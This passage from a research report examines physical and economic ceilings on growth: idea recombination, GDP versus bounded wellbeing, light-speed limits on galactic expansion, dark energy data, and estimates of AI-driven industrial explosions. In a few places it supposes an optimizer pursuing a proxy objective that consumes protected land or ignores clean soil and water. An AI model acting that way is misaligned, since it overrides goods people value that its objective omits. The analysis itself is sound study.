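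These are arguments from implausibility, and Karnofsky says he never intended his as a proof. He also admits that risk neutrality is a doubtful assumption. His strongest point is that growth of a few percent a year is only a couple of centuries old, so anyone who expects another hundred centuries of it needs more evidence than the trend alone. His argument also depends on defining growth as "really real growth", in which people get 2% more each year of whatever is valuable about the economy. Official GDP could keep rising without meeting that standard.

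### New ideas and new products

The best case for continued growth comes from economists who study ideas. Paul Romer emphasized that ideas are *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A kilogram of copper can go into only one motor at a time, but a better motor design can improve every motor. The number of possible designs is also enormous. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 ingredients from a list of 100, even before varying the proportions (arithmetic).

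Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth* models growth in which new ideas come from pairing old ones. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 possible pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas, a society would never run out of things to try. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. That work takes laboratories, computers and researchers, all of which use physical resources.

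There are enough possible combinations that inventors won't run out, but this does not show that the best ones get better without limit. Engineers could draw up trillions of designs for a heat engine, and none would exceed the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics allows. Many combinations are also useless; most sets of 10 ingredients, for example, would be inedible. Ideas can bring an economy closer to the known limits on physical tasks, but nobody knows whether there is a limit to the value of experiences.

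Satiation is another obstacle, because people gain less and less from more of the same goods. Philip Trammell's work on new products suggests a way around it, since people who gain little from more of what they already have can still gain a great deal from products that do not exist yet. A rich person in 1700 could buy any number of candles and horses but no antibiotics or recorded music. Judging future growth only by how quickly people tire of today's products could seriously underestimate its value.

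Variety alone, however, may not be enough on a fixed budget. Suppose a product gives *r*/(*r* + 1) units of wellbeing when it receives *r* units of resources, and people divide 10 units of resources equally among their products. One product gives 0.91 units of wellbeing, 10 products give 5 and 100 give 9.1. The total never reaches 10, because each product yields less than one unit of wellbeing per unit of resources. To pass 10, people would need new products that used resources better than the old ones. Variety could raise wellbeing indefinitely under a different formula, in which wellbeing per unit of resources rose without limit as each product's share shrank.

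### Rising GDP and bounded wellbeing

GDP could keep growing even if wellbeing had a maximum, because nothing in the way statisticians measure real growth limits how high the total can go. They work out how much the quantity of each good has changed, weight the changes by how much people spend on each good, and multiply the yearly results together, using a price index to remove inflation.

Suppose, for illustration, that wellbeing equals 100 − 100/*C*, where *C* is real consumption, and that consumption grows tenfold each century.

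| Century (illustration) | Real consumption | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 95 |
| 2 | 200 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 99.95 |

In the third century, consumption grows by the same factor as in the first, but wellbeing rises by less than half a point. Statisticians correctly count the increase as real growth, because people still prefer more to less and would pay for the additional goods. The index tracks proportional changes in what people buy, so it can rise a thousandfold while their lives barely improve.

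Noah Smith thinks satisfaction will eventually end growth. He suggests that people may find it easier to change their desires than to keep producing more, and that once they no longer wanted anything to change, they would have no reason to grow the economy.

The gap between GDP and wellbeing also explains some of the disagreement with Murphy. In the epilogue to the Do the Math dialogue, Murphy grants that life could keep getting better with fixed energy and fixed GDP, perhaps for thousands of years, though he doubts that it would improve by 2% a year. He had thought of this as development rather than growth. Noah Smith replies that economists would call it growth, and that Murphy has therefore conceded the whole argument. Smith overstates the concession, since Murphy still disputes the pace. But the two sides are closer on the long run than their tone suggests. Murphy, Hanson and Karnofsky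 all doubt that value can grow exponentially for many thousands of years on limited resources, and none of them can say at what level it would stop.

### Growth that helps omitted goods

Growth matters for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem only if it expands the feasible set in a way that leaves room for omitted attributes. GDP can rise without doing so. If people pay more each year for virtual entertainment, the economy grows, but towns don't get quieter and forests don't get larger. Growth relaxes the tradeoff for an omitted good only if it frees resources for that good or makes it cheaper to provide. Better medicine makes health cheaper. Email frees the trucks and paper that letters used, though an optimizer may use them for its own objective instead.

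Some omitted goods, such as quiet or wild land, need part of the fixed resource itself. The production function gives a rough idea of how growth would affect their price. Suppose people keep 10% of *R* out of production to protect such goods. The table shows how much output they give up.

| Produced inputs (illustration) | Output lost, σ = 0.5 | Output lost, σ = 1 | Output lost, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
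| 1 | 0.55% | 0.53% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 0.53% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 0.53% | 0.02% |

If other inputs replace the resource easily, the share of output lost by keeping the reserve falls almost to zero as the economy grows. If σ is 1, that share stays the same however rich people become. If substitution is poor, it rises from about 0.5% to nearly 10%, and most of the increase comes while the economy is still growing. People who care about quiet might accept any of these losses. A system that maximized output alone would use the reserve for production in every case, because even the smallest loss in the table is greater than zero.

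## Expansion beyond the Sun: why exponential growth cannot continue

A civilization that had used all the Sun's power could keep its resource budget growing for a very long time by expanding to other stars, of which the galaxy has at least 100 billion. But the budget could not keep growing at a constant percentage rate, because nothing travels faster than light.

### The cubic limit

Suppose a civilization spreads out from the Sun in every direction at speed *v*. After *t* years it has reached everything within a distance *vt*, a sphere with volume

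*V* = (4/3)π(*vt*)³.

If stars are evenly spread, the civilization's resources are proportional to this volume. Their growth rate is the volume added each year divided by the volume already reached:

4π*v*³*t*² / [(4/3)π*v*³*t*³] = 3/*t*.

A civilization that expands faster has more stars at every date, but its percentage growth rate is the same, 3/*t*, because the speed cancels out. One that started slowly could exceed 3/*t* for a while as it caught up, but it could never occupy more than the volume that light would have reached.

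The Milky Way is a disc about 1,000 light years thick near the Sun. Once the sphere is much wider than that, expansion adds stars mostly along the plane of the disc, so the number reached grows as *t*² and the growth rate falls towards 2/*t*.

| Years since departure (arithmetic) | Growth rate, evenly spread stars | Growth rate, flat disc |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2% |
| 150 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
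| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time, but under the cubic limit, each doubling takes 26% as long as the time since departure. That is 260 years after the first 1,000 years and 2,600 years after the first 10,000. The budget can keep rising, but its percentage growth rate eventually falls below any fixed rate, including the rate at which an optimizer might be reducing the omitted attributes' share.

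The last step of Murphy's extrapolation fails for this reason. At 2.3% a year, energy use would grow from the Sun's whole output to that of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy in 1,100 years. By then, a civilization expanding at the speed of light would have reached 1,100 light years from the Sun. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. Even if that density held throughout, a sphere of that radius would contain about 22 million stars, or 0.02% of the number the extrapolation requires (arithmetic).

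The shortage would begin some time after 3/*t* fell below 2.3% at 130 years, because the early expansion reaches far more stars than the civilization needs at first. At the same density, and with every star as bright as the Sun, demand would overtake supply after about 670 years (illustration). Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the shortage would actually begin earlier than that.

Light from Earth takes roughly 75,000 years to reach the far edge of the Milky Way's disc. Between there and Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years from Earth, there are only small satellite galaxies, so growth would nearly stop for more than two million years. Matter is spread fairly evenly only on scales above about 300 million light years. The cubic formula works well again at that distance, but the growth rate would by then be about 0.000001% a year (arithmetic).

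All these figures count everything the civilization has, however far away it is. Anything sent home from a star 1,000 light years away takes at least another 1,000 years to arrive. If we count only the stars that could have sent something back by year *t*, the radius halves and the volume falls to an eighth, but the growth rate is still 3/*t*.

### Collecting the energy of other stars

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed account of how such an expansion might work. In this scenario, builders take Mercury apart and turn half its mass into a Dyson swarm. They begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of the power is used to launch material into space, and new collectors beam power back to speed up the mining. Each batch of material takes five years to process and put in place. By their calculation, the planet is completely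 dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

The 31-year estimate has a problem with waste heat. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If that is a tenth of the energy used and the rest turns into heat on the planet, Mercury has to lose about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. To radiate even half of this in four years, Mercury's surface would have to be hotter than 10,000 K, which is hotter than the Sun's. At 1,000 K, radiating all of it would take about 120,000 years (illustration). The builders would have to be far more efficient than Armstrong and Sandberg assume, or do most of the processing in orbit with very large radiators. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling only as a concern for the planet's core.

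The finished swarm powers electromagnetic launchers that fire self-copying probes at other galaxies. Each probe uses a rocket to slow down on arrival, then lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself and eventually builds another swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the self-copying part weighs 30 grams, by analogy with seeds and bacteria. Their upper bound of 500 tonnes comes from a conservative 1980 design. The table shows how long it would take to launch probes to every galaxy within reach using the swarm's entire output.

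| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

If these estimates are even roughly right, energy is not the main obstacle to expansion, because thousands of years of launching is short compared with the journeys. Sending probes directly to each galaxy also avoids the delay of hopping from star to star, but the cubic limit still applies because it already assumes travel without stops.

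Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency their weakest assumptions. At 99% of light speed, a particle weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. They calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant targets, and they round this up to 40. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion (calculated for this report). No one has built a machine that can copy itself using material from an asteroid, let alone one that weighs 30 grams.

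### The affectable universe

The expansion of space also limits the total that can ever be reached. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates this limit under the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. As space stretches, light passes fewer and fewer galaxies each year. If *a*(*t*) is the size of the universe relative to today, light travelling for a short time d*t* covers a distance of *c* d*t*/*a*(*t*), measured in today's distances. Since *a*(*t*) grows exponentially, these distances shrink exponentially and their sum is finite. With a constant doubling time of 12 billion years, the sum would be 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years (arithmetic).

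Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion light years. He calls everything within that distance the *affectable universe*, the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach, even at the speed of light. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them become unreachable each year.

Three galaxies a year is a huge loss in absolute terms, but only about one part in five billion of the galaxies within reach. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of them, and waiting a billion would lose about 20%. Ord therefore sees little reason to hurry, because a tiny improvement in safety, spacecraft speed or what people do on arrival would justify a long delay. After about 150 billion years, though, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach, because gravity holds them together against the expansion.

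Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower than Ord's, partly because they count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. One launched at half the speed of light gets about 4 billion light years, while one that kept up that speed would get about 8 billion (arithmetic). Volume depends on the cube of distance, so a civilization expanding at a steady 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at full light speed.

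Ord puts the starlight available in the affectable universe at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 10²⁰ times the Sun's output. If the speed of light were not a limit, energy use growing at 2.3% a year would rise from the Sun's output to that total in about 2,000 years (our calculation). Reaching even half of the galaxies in that region would take 30 billion years at light speed.

Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilization could therefore get more energy from its matter than starlight provides. It could also raise its power by using the matter faster, but the matter would run out sooner. Over very long periods, its energy budget is a finite stock, like an oil reserve, rather than a permanent flow.

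### If dark energy changes over time

Ord's ceiling depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. Physicists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. The standard model sets *w* at −1, so the density of dark energy stays constant as space expands. Ord explains that for any *w* between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are within reach. If *w* is above −1/3, the ceiling disappears. If *w* stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) adds that the horizon around each point shrinks to nothing.

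Since 2024 there has been some evidence that *w* changes, mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). DESI maps galaxies and measures distances using a characteristic spacing between them, left by sound waves in the early universe. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026) reports that the second data release measures relative distances to around one percent. Researchers combine these distances with measurements of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and of the brightness of exploding stars called type Ia supernovae.

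The original combination favoured changing dark energy at up to 4.2 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a result that extreme about once in 37,000 tries (arithmetic). *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), from the Dark Energy Survey, reports that recalibrating the survey's supernovae lowered the figure to 3.2 sigma, or about one in 700 (arithmetic). Two other supernova catalogues give 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for how *w* might change and got 2.1 to 3.7 sigma. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

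Researchers disagree about how to interpret these numbers. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) calls the evidence a "dataset-dependent indication rather than a settled discovery" and warns that a small brightness error between near and distant supernovae could imitate the effect. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) points out that each new release repeats the same test, which changes what a given sigma means. It also cites a Bayesian comparison that slightly favours constant dark energy, at odds of about 1.8 to 1 (arithmetic). But *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) argues that the case is now stronger because the recalibrated catalogues agree better. Supernova errors also may not explain everything, since *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) describes a mismatch of 2 to 3.7 sigma between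 DESI and the CMB under the standard model, which changing dark energy would reduce.

The effect on the ceiling could be large. With the recalibrated Dark Energy Survey supernovae, the best fit puts *w* at about −0.80 today. If it stayed there, the affectable universe would have a radius of about 24 billion light years and contain about three times as many galaxies as Ord's figure (own calculation). But the fit also has *w* rising over time, by the formula

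*w* = −0.80 − 0.72(1 − *a*),

where *a* is again the size of the universe relative to today. Extended into the future, this passes −1/3 when *a* reaches 1.65, in roughly nine billion years (own calculation). If *w* then stayed above −1/3, there would be no limit on the number of galaxies within reach. The formula only summarizes past observations, though, and no theory requires the future to follow it.

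Even if the number of reachable galaxies were unlimited, resources could still be limited. Ord notes that most matter may decay before anyone arrives, and that other civilizations would probably claim some of the rest. Growth would also not be exponential, because galaxies would still be moving apart and the number reached would therefore grow more slowly than the cube of time. A few centuries after departure, the cubic limit is the same for any value of *w*.

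### Endless computation in a cooling universe

A finite stock of energy might still support an unlimited amount of thought if each thought used less energy than the last. Freeman Dyson proposed a way to do this in 1979. Krauss and Starkman explain his argument and then criticize it in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*.

Dyson assumed that a creature could be copied into a colder body that lived more slowly but had the same experiences. At half the temperature, it would live at half the speed and use a quarter of the power, so each moment of experience would take half the energy. But the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square, so below some temperature it could no longer cool itself.

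Dyson's solution was hibernation. Suppose the creature is awake for a fraction of the time proportional to its temperature *T*, and radiates heat while it sleeps. Its average rate of experience is then proportional to *T*², and its average rate of energy use to *T*³. If *T* falls as *t*^−0.4, the rate of energy use falls as *t*^−1.2 and the rate of experience as *t*^−0.8, so a finite amount of energy supports an unlimited amount of experience. Any exponent above 1/3 and up to 1/2 also works. Experience would accumulate extremely slowly, since with an exponent of 0.4, ten times as much experience takes 100,000 times as long (arithmetic).

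Krauss and Starkman reply that if dark energy is constant, a finite supply of energy can support only a finite amount of experience. The cosmic horizon around each observer then gives off faint radiation at a fixed temperature, and a creature needs extra energy to stay colder than its surroundings. The energy needed for each moment therefore stops falling.

They also argue that the plan fails in every other universe that expands forever. A civilization can gather only a finite amount of energy and matter. The alarm clocks that wake the sleepers use power and must eventually break. A mind with finite memory also has to erase old information to think anything new, and erasing it releases heat. Most generally, they argue that each such step leaves the system in a lower energy state, and a finite system has only finitely many such states.

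The reply based on constant dark energy is the strongest because it needs the fewest assumptions about minds and machines. For a universe with *w* above −1/3, Ord still thinks Dyson's scheme may just be possible. Krauss and Starkman acknowledge that exotic effects of gravity might provide a way out, and they expect the energy to last more than 10⁵⁰ years in any case.

Even if computation can't continue forever, a civilization might get far more of it from the same energy by waiting. Landauer's limit falls as the surroundings get colder, and the cosmic background is cooling from its present 2.7 K. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years a given amount of energy could erase a trillion times as many bits as it could today. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature reaches a floor of around 10⁻³⁰ K, where the same energy could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as today (arithmetic).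 On these numbers, one galaxy that waited could compute more than billions of galaxies that started now. In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that advanced civilizations might already be dormant for this reason. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer sleep of some animals. Ord cautions that hardware might not work at such low temperatures.

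Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rejected the claimed gain from waiting in 2019. The aestivation argument assumes that the entropy from erasing a bit can go only into the cosmic background. They pointed out that the universe today contains vast systems well below their maximum entropy, which can absorb one bit of entropy for each bit erased. A civilization can use these systems at any time, and a colder background does not improve the exchange. If they are right, a civilization gains nothing by waiting, and the stars it could have used burn out in the meantime.

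## How soon AI-speed growth would reach the ceilings

If energy use keeps growing at 2.3% a year, it will reach the limits on sunlight and heat in centuries, and the Sun's whole output in more than a thousand years. That rate comes from an economy in which machines need people to build and run them. Robots that could build more robots would remove that need, and energy use might then reach the same limits within decades.

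### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how this could happen. They call it a "rough research note" and say they have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

At first, AI systems would direct human workers, for example by watching through a camera and giving advice in real time. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, firms would be about three times as well run, and people who had lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. Once human labour reached its limits, robots would take over physical work, including building more robots, so production would speed up as their numbers grew. Much later, microscopic machines might replace these robots, since small things can usually copy themselves faster than large ones.

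Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling of the robot stock would take. The first starts from US manufacturing, which had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value (the note prints billions, which doesn't affect the ratio), so it could reproduce its capital in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management would shorten this. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories for fast growth lengthens this estimate, and cheap AI labour shortens it. After these adjustments, both methods give about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

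Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the stock of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. As an illustration, suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. Twelve doublings, a 4,096-fold increase, take less than six years. If the pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something has to limit the speed of growth.

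A Forethought note uses biology to estimate the fastest possible doubling time for robots. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so the note puts the limit at days or weeks. Rats show that something with a brain can replicate in weeks, but they are weaker evidence about how fast a network of factories could do so, since it also has to make computer chips.

The note also estimates that doubling times would fall below a day before Earth ran out of room for robots. This estimate depends heavily on how fast robot costs fall, and Forethought admits it has no trustworthy data on that. As an illustration, suppose a million robots use one kilowatt each. They could double about 23 times before their power use reached 10,000 TW, enough waste heat to warm Earth by about 6 °C. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the robot population, the last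 doublings would take about three days each. If it doubled after every two, they would take about four hours.

### What present methods allow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate from industrial statistics. Binder concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

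The estimate starts from US input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. Binder adds data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how quickly they wear out. If nobody consumes anything, all output goes to three uses: materials for production, replacements for worn-out capital, and new capital. When every industry grows at the same rate *g*, this means

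*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*,

where *x* lists the output of 398 sectors. The matrices *A*, *D* and *K* give the materials, replacements and capital that each sector needs per unit of output. Solving for *g* gives the fastest growth that these production methods can sustain, known as the von Neumann growth rate.

With only one sector, the equation becomes *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*k*. For illustration, suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and requires 80 cents of capital. Investing the remaining 40 cents can expand the capital by half each year.

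Binder replaces the workers in the tables with computing and $30,000 robots, and allows for construction delays and poorer ores. With factories running at emergency levels, *g* is 0.59 a year in continuous terms, so the economy grows by about 80% a year and doubles in 1.2 years. Running every factory nonstop would shorten the doubling time to nine months. If people consumed part of the output, a standard model of saving gives doubling times of about 2.2 years at emergency levels and 1.2 years with factories running nonstop. The cost of robots makes little difference, because the main constraint is how quickly machines and buildings can produce more of themselves.

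The US economy could not start growing that fast immediately, because it produces too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the transition while keeping consumption from falling. Binder considers energy output the best single measure of the economy's size. If half of output goes to investment and construction takes half a year, energy output first doubles 4.3 years after full automation and doubles again 2.3 years later. Rapid growth would not require the whole country to take part. In a simpler model, diverting 0.1% of GDP into self-reproducing factories doubles total output in about twelve years.

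*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shortens the estimated doubling time to four to eight months, still without new technology. Factories without people don't need offices or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. Some old methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill used more workers than a modern one but tied up less capital per ton, which is an advantage when labour is nearly free.

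Construction delays would matter more as growth sped up. If a unit of capital makes *k* units of new capital a year, and each takes *L* years to come into use, the growth rate satisfies

*g* = *k*e^(−*gL*).

With a half-year delay, making machines ten times as productive (raising *k* from 1 to 10) raises the growth rate *g* less than fourfold, from 0.70 to 2.65 (arithmetic).

### Solar power that repays its energy in ten days

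Better technology could speed up growth further, and Binder examines by how much for energy. An energy system's *energy payback time* is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If the payback time is *T* and all the energy goes into building more of the system, output can grow at a rate of at most 1/*T*, so doubling takes at least 0.69*T*. Binder estimates that solar power built with present methods would have a payback time of about 1.6 years in an electrified economy.

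Most of a normal panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, a panel would only have to last long enough to help build more panels. Binder's design, developed with help from an AI model, is a thin sheet like the plastic film farmers spread over soil. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year. With iron-based batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. If factories could make its materials with the minimum energy that chemistry allows, this would take three or four days.

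Those payback times leave out the energy needed to build the factories. After adding this energy and allowing for delays in construction and transport, Binder finds that the fastest possible doubling time for the energy supply is between ten days and a month, depending on the design.

This bound covers only energy production. Chips, robots and vehicles have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might hold growth back more. The design also depends on light-absorbing materials that manufacturers have not yet produced at scale. Its batteries need a catalyst that works for a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. The evidence is therefore much stronger for doubling every year with present factories than for doubling every month with future ones.

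### From growth rates to dates

Binder's doubling times limit the growth rate, so they do not determine how large the economy can become. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that a ceiling makes a growth curve level off, while a maximum percentage growth rate makes it settle into an ordinary exponential, which can continue until it meets a ceiling. An energy supply that doubled every month would stay within Binder's bound and still grow from 20 TW to 6,000 TW in about eight months (arithmetic).

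Binder puts the power available from solar panels on all the world's land at 6,000 TW. The table shows how long it would take to grow from 20 TW, slightly more than the world uses now, to that level and several others.

| Limit (arithmetic) | Power, TW | Years at 2.3% | Years at 15% | Years at 30% | Years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 251 | 41 | 22 | 8 |
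| 6 °C of warming from fusion or other stored energy | 10,000 | 273 | 44 | 24 | 9 |
| All sunlight that strikes Earth | 173,000 | 399 | 65 | 35 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,345 | 219 | 117 | 44 |

The percentages refer to growth in energy use, not in economic output.

The dates in the last column are too early for Binder's economy, because 100% growth could not begin immediately. As an illustration, if the first two doublings took 6.6 years in total, as in Binder's transition model, and each later one took 1.2 to 2.2 years, energy use would reach 6,000 TW about 14 to 20 years after full automation.

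Growth would also probably slow before it reached a ceiling. As an illustration, if growth followed an S-shaped curve that began at 30% a year, energy use would reach half of a 6,000 TW ceiling after 22 years and 90% after 30. The town in the first section would then have several years of slower growth before its budget became fixed.

The last row of the table is the least realistic at high growth rates. At 100% a year, builders would have to build half of the Dyson swarm in the final year. Armstrong and Sandberg would dismantle Mercury for the material, but the planet could not shed the heat from dismantling nearly that fast. This limit on the growth rate could delay reaching the ceiling by a long time.

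Material shortages could also stop solar power from reaching 6,000 TW. Binder's figures for some of the elements in the design are below, in millions of tonnes. Reserves are deposits that miners can profitably extract today, and resources also include known deposits that they can't.

| Element | Needed for 1,000 TW | Needed for 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
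| Copper | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Nickel | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Tin | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Iodine | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |

By these figures, the design would exhaust copper reserves at about 1,100 TW and known resources at about 1,700 TW, just over a quarter of the full amount (arithmetic). Binder, by contrast, writes that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land. Undiscovered deposits might supply the remaining copper, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though it makes the equipment somewhat bulkier. If growth stopped at 1,700 TW, an economy growing 30% a year would reach its ceiling after 17 years instead of 22 (arithmetic), so a severe material shortage would end growth only a few years sooner.

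Covering all the land with solar panels would leave no room for farms, towns or forests. It would also heat the planet. If the panels added one unit of heat for each unit of electricity, as in the earlier example, producing 6,000 TW would warm Earth by about 3.5 °C (illustration).

### A boiling Earth in 67 years?

Nachtrieb and Smith suggest that AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3% a year to 15%. They calculate that at 15%, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years.

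The calculation applies the growth rate of a small industry to all the energy the world uses. It starts from 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 TW, which covers transport, heating and steelmaking as well as computing. The 15% growth rate comes from International Energy Agency figures on data-centre capacity over the last five years. Nachtrieb and Smith openly assume that AI will be the main driver of energy use in the long term, but it cannot be the main driver from the first year.

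Sharma estimates that data centres used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024. If only that part grew at 15% a year, it would take 40 years to reach the world's present energy use. Earth would reach boiling point after about 107 years, instead of 67 if all energy use grew at that rate. Warming of 6 °C would come after about 82 years instead of 41 (arithmetic). Even these later dates are much earlier than those at 2.3% growth.

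Nachtrieb and Smith also project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050, starting from a 1.5% share in 2024. By simple arithmetic, if AI's use grew at 15% a year and other use at 2% to 3%, AI's use would match all other use between about 2056 and 2059.

Their computer simulation avoids the main problem because it gives AI and other energy demand separate starting levels and grows them at 15% and 2% a year. In the simulation, solar panels cover the land by about 2100, and fusion exhausts the deuterium in seawater by 2200. But it tracks energy supply and apparently not waste heat. By this report's calculation, Earth would reach the boiling point of water around 2120 or 2130 on this path, some 70 years before the deuterium ran out.

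The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) treats 67 years as an upper bound, since Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached boiling point. The point about heat is fair, but the post wrongly assumes that the starting demand covers only data centres. Starting with data centres alone would give the later date.

### Whether growth will be that fast

AI itself is already growing explosively. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that in 2024 and 2025, US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year, computing capacity by over 200%, and quality-adjusted AI output by more than 2,000%. World energy use grew by only 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. An industry can grow this quickly for a while by drawing money, chips and power from a much larger economy. But at 140% a year, spending would rise about 6,300-fold in a decade, so it must slow unless the rest of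 the economy starts growing much faster too.

Nachtrieb and Smith suggest several reasons why AI might slow down. Higher electricity prices could make it less profitable, more efficient chips could reduce its need for power, and developers could run short of human-written text for training.

The economists Jones and Tonetti give a broader reason to expect slow growth. An economy depends on many tasks, and the least productive ones hold back the rest. In their accounts of US industry, machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than workers, but most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines and workers continued to improve, 87% of the growth between 1950 and 2023 in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that produce it) would not have happened. Machines would have become far better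 at their old tasks, but Jones and Tonetti find that the tasks where productivity rose slowly would have held back output.

This is good evidence that impressive progress in some tasks need not speed up the whole economy. In the baseline projection, growth eventually explodes, but the acceleration raises output by only about 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. These results do not contradict Binder's calculation, which assumes that machines already do everything. Binder accepts that this assumption is the crux and argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen.

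Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is reasonable, because input–output tables contain no information about when robots will be able to replace plumbers or whether governments will let them.

According to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable, which is a reason to expect growth once it becomes possible. If two equal countries could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the productive capacity of the second after two years. Governments that feared their rivals would find this hard to ignore, though treaties or strict limits on robots could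 still slow both sides.

Herrmann-Pillath (2025), in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, argues that physics rules out explosive growth from the start. He points out that real computers cannot reach Landauer's limit and that current AI models are especially wasteful. He also argues that AI probably cannot compute its own best design, and that people would respond to better efficiency by using more computing, so total energy use would still rise.

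These points do not support his conclusion that AI cannot cause explosive growth. An engineer can improve a machine without finding the best possible one, and a wasteful process can grow quickly if it produces enough energy to build more of itself. Rising energy use would make growth reach the ceilings sooner but would not stop it from starting. He gives no estimate of when the constraints would take effect.

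His concern about materials is more persuasive. He expects that faster growth would make people replace products sooner and move more materials through the economy. Binder's fastest designs fit this pattern because they depend on equipment that wears out quickly. Covering all the world's land with one-year solar film would take about 15 billion tonnes of film every year (arithmetic). If an optimizer's proxy objective omitted clean soil and water, it would have no reason to choose a more durable panel that slowed growth.

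In an online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one commenter guessed that shortages won't stop growth, because people have always found substitutes, used resources more efficiently or improved their mining. A reader replied that limited resources held populations back for most of human history. The modern record is encouraging, but it covers only a few centuries of growth at a few percent a year. Finding a substitute for copper would be harder if demand doubled every year.

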